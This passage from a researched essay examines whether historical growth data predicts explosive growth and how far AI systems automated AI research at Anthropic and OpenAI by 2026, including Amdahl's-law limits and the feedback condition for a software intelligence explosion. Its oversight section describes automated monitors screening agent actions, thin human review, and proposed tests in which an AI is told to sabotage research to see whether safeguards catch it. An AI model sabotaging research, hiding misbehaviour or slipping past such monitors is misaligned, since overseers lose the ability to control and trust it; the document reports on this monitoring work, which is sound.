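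Extrapolating from different historical periods separately raises a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's data, finds that the growth trend from the year 0 to 500, if extended, would reach infinity between 1700 and 2000. The trend from 500 to 1000 would do so around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 in the late twentieth century.

### What anyone knows about the year 1

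All these curves depend on figures for ancient populations and incomes, for which the evidence is thin. Roodman takes most of his early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had occasionally guessed. For incomes he uses Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

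In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tests what he calls the *Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis*, the claim that the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, he notes, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

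Errors of this size matter because the conclusion depends heavily on a few data points. A calculation by Christiano, in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, shows how. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate during the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by 13,000. A world of roughly two hundred million people in the year 1 would then have had about 15,000 in 10,000 BCE, which is far too few, so growth must have accelerated. But suppose the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation then gives a hundredfold increase from a starting population of around two million. That is not far from the 4 million in Roodman's series, given how uncertain that number is, so the figures would show hardly any acceleration. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, agreed that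 errors in the figure for the year 1 could easily be this large, and provisionally stopped using the period as evidence.

Garfinkel also looked for better data. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population, because more people leave more remains. These series often show a single burst of growth in a region, with no steady acceleration, and the studies tend to link the burst to the start of intensive agriculture there. He put the chance that the series are useless for this question at about one in three. Genetic estimates were even less helpful. They measure *effective population size*, which depends on genetic diversity and can shrink while the number of people grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out another and spreads over its land.

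He concludes that almost nothing in the data shows that the industrial acceleration continued an older trend. He doesn't think the data prove constant growth before 1700 either, though he considers the best of them weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

Roodman checked whether bad data could have produced his result. He tried raising all the older figures, with the largest adjustments for the most ancient, and tried lowering them by the same margins. *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date between 2043 and 2050. This makes a general bias, such as a habit of underestimating ancient populations, less of a concern. It doesn't resolve the worry about the year 1, because the test moves neighbouring figures in the same direction, while the growth rate between two dates is distorted by differences between their errors.

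### Is *B* equal to 1, or merely above 0?

Roodman's main objection was to the hypothesis itself. Growth in exact proportion to the size of the economy means that *B* is 1, as in the simplest version of Kremer's model. Roodman said that if 1 was the target, a better title for Garfinkel's essay would have been "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" The curve reaches infinity at any value of *B* above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so evidence against a value of 1 doesn't weaken his case.

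Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* exceeds 0 is the more important question, and that his essay had switched between the two questions in a way that could mislead. But he had also fitted a curve to the population estimates up to 1700 with *B* left free, and the plausible range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0 and falls well short of 1, and Roodman's 0.55 is just above it. Taken at face value, the pre-industrial figures are therefore consistent with both exponential growth and an acceleration nearly as strong as the one Roodman estimates.

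The claim that *B* is above 0 is much weaker than the claim that output will explode this century, because with a small positive *B*, output may not reach infinity for many centuries. Predicting a date in the 2040s requires a reasonably exact value of *B*, and *B* must have stayed the same for twelve thousand years.

### Jumps instead of a curve

Garfinkel leans towards an alternative that he calls a *phase transition*. In this account, pre-industrial economies grew slowly for reasons specific to them, until something removed a barrier or started a new feedback around the time of the industrial revolution and growth rose to a higher level. On this view, farming and industry changed how growth worked, whereas Roodman treats them as fluctuations around a single long-run trend of accelerating growth.

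Several facts favour the alternative. The industrial revolution was extremely local. Britain made a disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, equally advanced by many accounts and with roughly thirty times as many people, made few. A theory in which more people produce more ideas does not obviously predict this. Growth also differs enormously between modern countries of similar size. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so bad institutions can hold growth down for decades. Pre-industrial states may all have had barriers of this kind. Finally, until coal became widely usable, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much people could make or move.

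The weakness of the phase-transition story is its flexibility. Christiano pointed out that a model with three separate eras has many more adjustable numbers than Roodman's, so we should prefer it only if it fits the data much better. He also thought it fits the data after 1500, the best available, very badly. Garfinkel replied that the early part of this period includes a fluke, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, and that a messy transition need not follow a neat curve. Both points are fair, but they leave his alternative hard to test because it doesn't predict exactly how growth should have looked.

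The historian Anton Howes added a reason to distrust smooth curves of any kind. An improvement such as the tractor gives large gains to its first users and smaller gains to later ones, until every farm has one. Growth in total output is a series of such finite gains. When they come close together, growth looks steady or accelerating, even if the gains are unrelated.

Roodman conceded that the jumps may well be the better description, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he denied that a history of jumps implies a calmer future, and he could point to earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson in support.

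*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of world output into three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own constant growth rate. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In a 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave the present doubling time as 15 years. If growth speeds up a hundredfold with each mode, output doubled in very roughly 1,500 years under farming and 150,000 years under hunting, and would double in about eight weeks in a new mode.

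Hanson himself called the inference weak. Three modes have only two transitions between them, which is too few to establish a pattern. His forecasts for the next mode also shifted with the details of the fit. The 1998 announcement gave a doubling time of between one month and four years for a mode starting within about fifty years, while the 2000 version of the paper gave a doubling time of days. Roodman raised a deeper objection: taken literally, the equations imply that the seeds of farming, industry and every later revolution were already present two million years ago and only needed time to become visible. The equations do not explain what sets off a new mode.

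### The years since 1960

Recent growth fits neither Roodman's model nor Hanson's well. Roodman's curve implies that growth should have kept rising, but since 1960 his observations have fallen steadily lower within the model's predicted range. In Hanson's industrial mode, output should have kept doubling every 15 years, but the latest doubling took 19. Part of recent world growth also came from poorer countries catching up, which they can do only once. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

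The acceleration theory can explain this only by adding a cause, most obviously the fall in birth rates. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that growth theory together with this fall can explain both the ten-thousand-year acceleration and the steady growth of the richest countries over the past 150 years. This is a good explanation, since the fall is well documented and came at about the right time. But once the theory includes it, a curve fitted to the whole of history no longer predicts a date for explosive growth, because the feedback loop that produced the curve has stopped.

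Steady growth also needs an added cause. Roodman shows that constant growth almost never occurs in standard growth models if every input depends on output. Economists obtain it by assuming that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Charles Jones proposed population growth as the most plausible cause. But population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and economic growth per person did not fall with it. The rising share of people in research may have made up the difference, but only for a time. Two centuries of steady growth are therefore a poor basis for ruling out either a slowdown or another acceleration.

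### What the record can bear

The historical record cannot support a prediction of the date of a growth explosion. That prediction would require growth to have followed one process with fixed parameters from the Stone Age to the present, and Roodman's own tests reject this for the past two centuries.

The argument that growth has sped up before, so it can again, needs much less evidence. It holds even if the ancient population figures are worthless, because growth was undoubtedly slow in the distant past and is fast now. Garfinkel accepts it. He reasons that if growth jumped twice in history, a simple guess puts the odds of at least one more jump above even, depending on one's starting assumptions, though we can't infer when it would happen. Christiano thinks history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" on whether an acceleration is coming soon, but observes that this is already a large step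 away from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Roodman's Open Philanthropy colleague Holden Karnofsky, considers how much of the case for rapid change through AI would remain if growth had not accelerated smoothly. Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to smooth acceleration. If better data undermined that fit, he would fall back on Hanson's modes, which point to a new mode within the next century that doubles output in roughly two weeks or less. He admits that there are no strong reasons to expect the modes to follow a pattern, so this argument is no stronger than the one it would replace. His other two arguments hold up better. In reply to people who demand extraordinary proof of any break with constant growth, he points out that growth has not been constant over the long run, whether it changed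 smoothly or in jumps. He also notes that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods, a result that doesn't depend on estimates of ancient populations. Karnofsky thinks that losing the historical fit would weaken his overall case somewhat but leave its conclusions about right.

This assessment is fair as far as the theory goes, but without the long curve there is no independent historical forecast of when an acceleration will come. The case then has to rest on evidence that machines can do the work.

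## How much AI research machines now do

By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and running many of the experiments, while people still chose nearly all of the research questions. The effect on the pace of AI progress is much less certain. Almost all of the evidence comes from the companies' own voluntary releases, which CSET calls patchy and considers insufficient for measuring or forecasting the trend.

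### Which tasks machines can do

Automation has reached some AI research tasks much sooner than others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The list is named after O\*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, which economists use to study automation. O\*NET is too vague to break down AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

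The table uses a coarser division and relies mostly on the companies' own reports.

| Task | State in autumn 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | mostly human | set priorities, abandon dead ends |
| Designing experiments | assisted, and automated in a few projects with a fixed goal | pick the problem and decide how to score the answers |
| Writing code | mostly automated | state the goal, review some of the result |
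| Running and debugging | largely automated for short tasks | step in when longer tasks go wrong |
| Interpreting results | assisted | decide which results to trust |

This is roughly the order researchers expected. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

Coding has changed the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that go into production and that it can trace to Claude. It misses some of Claude's lines, and the rest of the code includes lines that other software generated automatically, so people probably typed well under a fifth of the total. Anthropic's leaders have put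 Claude's share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

Machines have also become good at keeping experiments running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours, a job that usually takes two to three days. This is a single anecdote, and a company can choose which ones to publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a more systematic sign. Researchers there have been posting fewer requests for technical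 help in one of the main internal channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the requests have not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

Claude can outperform people when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 the best model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a later model, Mythos Preview, reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

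There is less evidence on how well machines design experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent. They designed every experiment, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

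Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, though choosing the next step of an investigation is a much smaller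 decision than choosing what to investigate.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It classified the text that its researchers' coding agents produced and found that every kind of research activity grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This measure probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program.

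AI systems are also less reliable when they have to take a project from idea to finished paper. Their ideas often turn out worse once put into practice, and systems that do the whole job on their own have not yet consistently met the standards of major conferences and journals.

### What counts as "leading" research, or as an intern

Anthropic has tried to summarize all this in one number. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which rates a task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

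In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* puts the share at less than 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above and none reached level 5, so AI "collaborated" (level 3) on roughly two thirds of it.

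Anthropic calls the index a prototype, with good reason. The company built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI considers its scale quite subjective and expects it would be tricky to turn task ratings into a single trend, because nobody knows which tasks machines must master before an intelligence explosion could begin. For example, AI systems might never need to write summary memos if they have other ways to share findings.

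The definition of "leads" also leaves room for doubt. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. A task can move from level 3 to level 4 because the AI has improved, or because the person has stopped checking closely. Outsiders may soon be able to tell which has happened. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

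On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents had done on researchers' tasks. Someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers therefore can't count on the system to finish several days' work without help.

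OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But its agents still need a good deal of human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. It calculates this figure by adding up the time agents ran and dividing by eight hours, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

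### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Three of Anthropic's figures for 2026 appear to contradict one another. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

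The three figures can all be right because they measure different things. The eightfold increase is in lines of code, and Anthropic says this measure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on them.

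The fourfold figure covers people's own work and rests on their guesses. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra jobs, but it expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or what the question meant. Research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also shows that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* report of February 2026, METR also objects to Anthropic's use of staff surveys because calibrated answers are hard to get.

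Controlled experiments can avoid guesswork. Bodkin and colleagues cite a series by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the code and their ability to debug it, and on average did not make them significantly more efficient. Learning a new tool is an unusual task, so this result doesn't refute Anthropic's figures for experts working on their own systems.

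Even if every estimate of task speed were accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less, because the steps that AI does not accelerate take up more and more of the time. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*. If machines do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time and that AI makes it eight times faster. The project then runs only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would no more than double its speed.

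Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. OpenAI likewise doubts that overall progress will keep pace with its figures for coding and experiments. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown significantly, so AI does not explain all of the increase.

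Anthropic argues, reasonably, that the part of AI research people still do matters less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, the kind of work Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good questions, each researcher can direct much more work than before. This argument supports a considerable speed-up, but the limit in Amdahl's law remains because people still have to decide which of the extra results to believe.

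Even a speed-up of less than twofold matters. At one and a half times the old pace, three years of progress would take two years. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before machines could do all of it.

### What would be worth counting

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures to fill the gaps in this evidence in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They want companies to track how much research AI does, how quickly AI improves as a result, and the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much human control the research needs and how much people exercise. The table lists some of the measures.

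| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| How much of the research do machines do? | how researchers spend their hours; the share of research spending that goes on computing power; the computing power that AI uses inside the company |
| Is AI improving faster? | the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability |
| Is safety research keeping up? | AI's performance on safety tasks and on other research tasks; the productivity gains that different teams report |
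| Can people still control the work? | defects in AI's output, by how closely people checked it; attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour; actions that AI may take without approval |

The second row comes closest to measuring progress itself. If reaching a fixed test score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled. If automation were speeding up discovery, we would expect a large and sustained rise in the rate of these gains. Tests of AI on research tasks are easier to run, but most concern software engineering, and they lack the unclear goals and long delays of real projects.

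Chan and colleagues stress that no measure is reliable alone. A drop in the number of researchers could be due to more automation or just a smaller budget. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its output also contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change by itself. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

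The companies have begun to release some numbers of this kind. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power for safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so these figures may be somewhat low.

Its figures on oversight suggest that people can inspect little of the work. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A separate system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. These numbers don't measure how much misbehaviour both systems missed.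 To find out, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it.

Bodkin and colleagues find signs that people are paying less attention elsewhere too. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown, but people write fewer review comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks "at raw code anymore". They argue that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish tests whether staff understand the work they approve, and neither company has said what level of automation would make it stop.

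The figures needed to judge whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development are also missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. They also ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would measure its contribution far more directly than the share of code it writes.

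## When AI research speeds itself up

Suppose AI took over all the work people still do at the leading AI companies, including choosing the research questions. Each company would immediately have far more researchers, because training a leading model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the chips used to train a leading model at the time could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number would probably reach many millions within a few years.

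A copy may do much less work than a person in the same time. If the first systems that can do the whole job need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would then reduce the thinking time they need.

Even a one-off jump in research effort would speed up AI progress. Forethought estimates that *software efficiency* (how little computing power an AI system needs to reach a given level of ability) doubles about every six months, and guesses that the extra researchers might cut that to a month or two. Progress after that depends on a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the loop may speed up or slow down.

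### Once round the loop

A toy example from Forethought shows how progress can slow down even as the AI workforce keeps doubling. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

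If each doubling instead requires only 50% more work than the one before, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

The dividing line is where the work needed doubles each time. If the number of papers needed goes from two to four to eight, the growing workforce exactly keeps up, and every doubling takes two months.

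### The condition on *r*

The Jones equation turns this into a general rule. It gives the growth rate of a technology as θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^(1 − φ). Let *A* be software efficiency, which serves as the stock of ideas. With machines doing all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting *A* in place of research effort gives

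growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − (1 − φ)).

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than 1 − φ. Equivalently, progress accelerates if the returns to research, *r* = λ ÷ (1 − φ), are above 1, and it slows if they are below 1. The condition for acceleration was easier to meet for the whole economy, because extra machines supplied much of the extra output and technology had to provide only the rest. Here the chips are fixed, so software has to provide all the extra output.

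Each doubling takes 2^(−λ(1 − 1/*r*)) times as long as the last. The table sets λ to 1 and starts with a doubling time of two months, the slower end of Forethought's guess.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4 months | 49 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.3 months | 13 months |
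| 1.9 | 0.72 | 16 days | 7 months |

If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. For a given *r*, this does not change the threshold, but growth speeds up or slows down more gradually. With *r* at 1.9, each doubling takes 0.85 times as long as the last if λ is 0.5, compared with 0.72 times if λ is 1.

The threshold matters less in the short run than one might expect. In the top row, software still improves a thousandfold in about four years, even though progress is fading. At today's six-month doublings that would take five years, and companies achieved those doublings while rapidly hiring people and buying chips. Forethought considers a less favorable case, in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. The same gain would take two and a half years at the present pace.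 This would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, because years of progress would happen in months, even though the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

### Estimating *r* from human research

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought collects estimates from several fields, and all but the last in the table come from Epoch AI.

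| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's leading AI systems, but its estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It was calculated by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

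These fields don't include language models, so Forethought adjusts the numbers. Better ways of using trained models add to the gains in training efficiency, which might raise *r* by a factor of up to two. Efficiency figures also leave out entirely new abilities, which might double *r* again. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and with a fixed stock of chips the guess falls to between 0.5 and 2.

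The final range includes both outcomes and depends more on judgement than on measurement. Each upward adjustment could double *r*, whereas the image-recognition estimate is only 1.4 times the threshold.

Another weakness is how the image-recognition estimate measures research effort. It counts the researchers in the field, but those researchers were also running more and larger experiments every year. If part of the progress came from the extra computing power, effort grew faster than the headcount and the true *r* is lower. For example, if efficiency grows by 28 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 20 per cent, *r* is 1.4. But if researchers and equipment together grew by 40 per cent, *r* is 0.7, and the forecast changes from acceleration to fading. The headcount could also exaggerate the growth of effort, because a booming field may attract less able recruits.

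Cunningham and colleagues try to count every research input, weighting each one's growth by its share of research spending. They reason that a company that keeps its costs down spends most on the inputs that contribute most. The number of staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The companies don't publish the spending shares, but because both inputs grew at similar rates, research effort roughly tripled each year whatever the shares were. Algorithmic progress is also commonly estimated at a tripling each year. Dividing the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of research effort gives an *r* of about 1, which is the threshold.

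That number is only a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples each year, these imply values of *r* from about 0.4 to 2.1. The method also assumes that progress has been growing at a steady rate, which would stop being true if the feedback began to speed it up.

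Press accounts of the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues give higher values, an *r* of about 1.2 to 1.9, with a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half. If the speed-up refers to the pace of progress, then in the simple model with λ at 1 and an *r* of 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast after seven doublings, when software is about 130 times as efficient. For this to happen in eighteen months, the first doubling has to take between five and six months, about as long as doublings take now. At an *r* of 1.2, the same speed-up takes twenty doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency, and the first doubling has to take little more than two months. So at the lower value, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in the number of researchers, and the feedback adds to it slowly.

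### When machines do only part of the work

The condition on *r* assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. As long as people do an important part of the research, it will rise by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links and ask how strongly each one passes on an improvement. They call the result a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps speeding up although people, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. The condition is

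*r* × (growth in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

Each of the three factors is an *elasticity*, or close to one. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Because the factors are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

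Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold (by a factor of *e*, the base of natural logarithms), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that halving the compute an algorithm needs raises capability as much as doubling the compute, so a doubling of efficiency also adds 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort. That requires 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

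Nobody has measured the effect of a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues can only estimate an average since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI multiplies their output by four. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop would have needed a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

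Nine per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's estimate of the increase in their own output, which rises more than research as a whole. It also concerns Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

The conclusion also depends on *r*, which is almost as uncertain. The table shows the product of the three links for several values of *r*. A result above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

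| Gain in research effort over the 16 points | Per point | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| twelvefold | 16% | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.92 |

If *r* is at the top of the range that the press reports for Chan and colleagues, the fourfold gain would be just enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But this assumes the most favourable value for both numbers. With a twofold gain, *r* would have to be about 3.6. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore fairly safe, though the exact threshold of 15 per cent is less certain.

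The 9 per cent figure is a less safe guide to the next few years, because it is an average over a period in which AI went from little help to a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the return per point to keep rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which a company would hardly allow if the agents were not useful. If, say, half of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the latest return would be about 17 per cent per point, already above the threshold, though no published data can confirm or rule this out.

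Holding chips fixed also leaves out a second source of feedback, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their model and find that they can make the system accelerate when the software loop alone is too weak to do so. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Do machine researchers run out of ideas sooner?

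All these calculations assume that machine effort meets the same diminishing returns as human effort, but there is some evidence against that. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with the volunteers suggested that each 1 per cent of speed-up costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

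Agents of this kind find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. Running more copies would help little, and an *r* measured on human researchers would be too optimistic. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, and later models may search more widely, so the results are a reason for caution about using human data but are too limited to estimate *r* for agents.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost. They think AI will help most where it can check an answer cheaply, as in making a program run faster, and least with the basic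 design of a model, where testing an idea is expensive. The feedback could then accelerate progress on tasks that are easy to check without much improving abilities that are harder to test. Shortages of data and of chips for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop.

### The time each round takes

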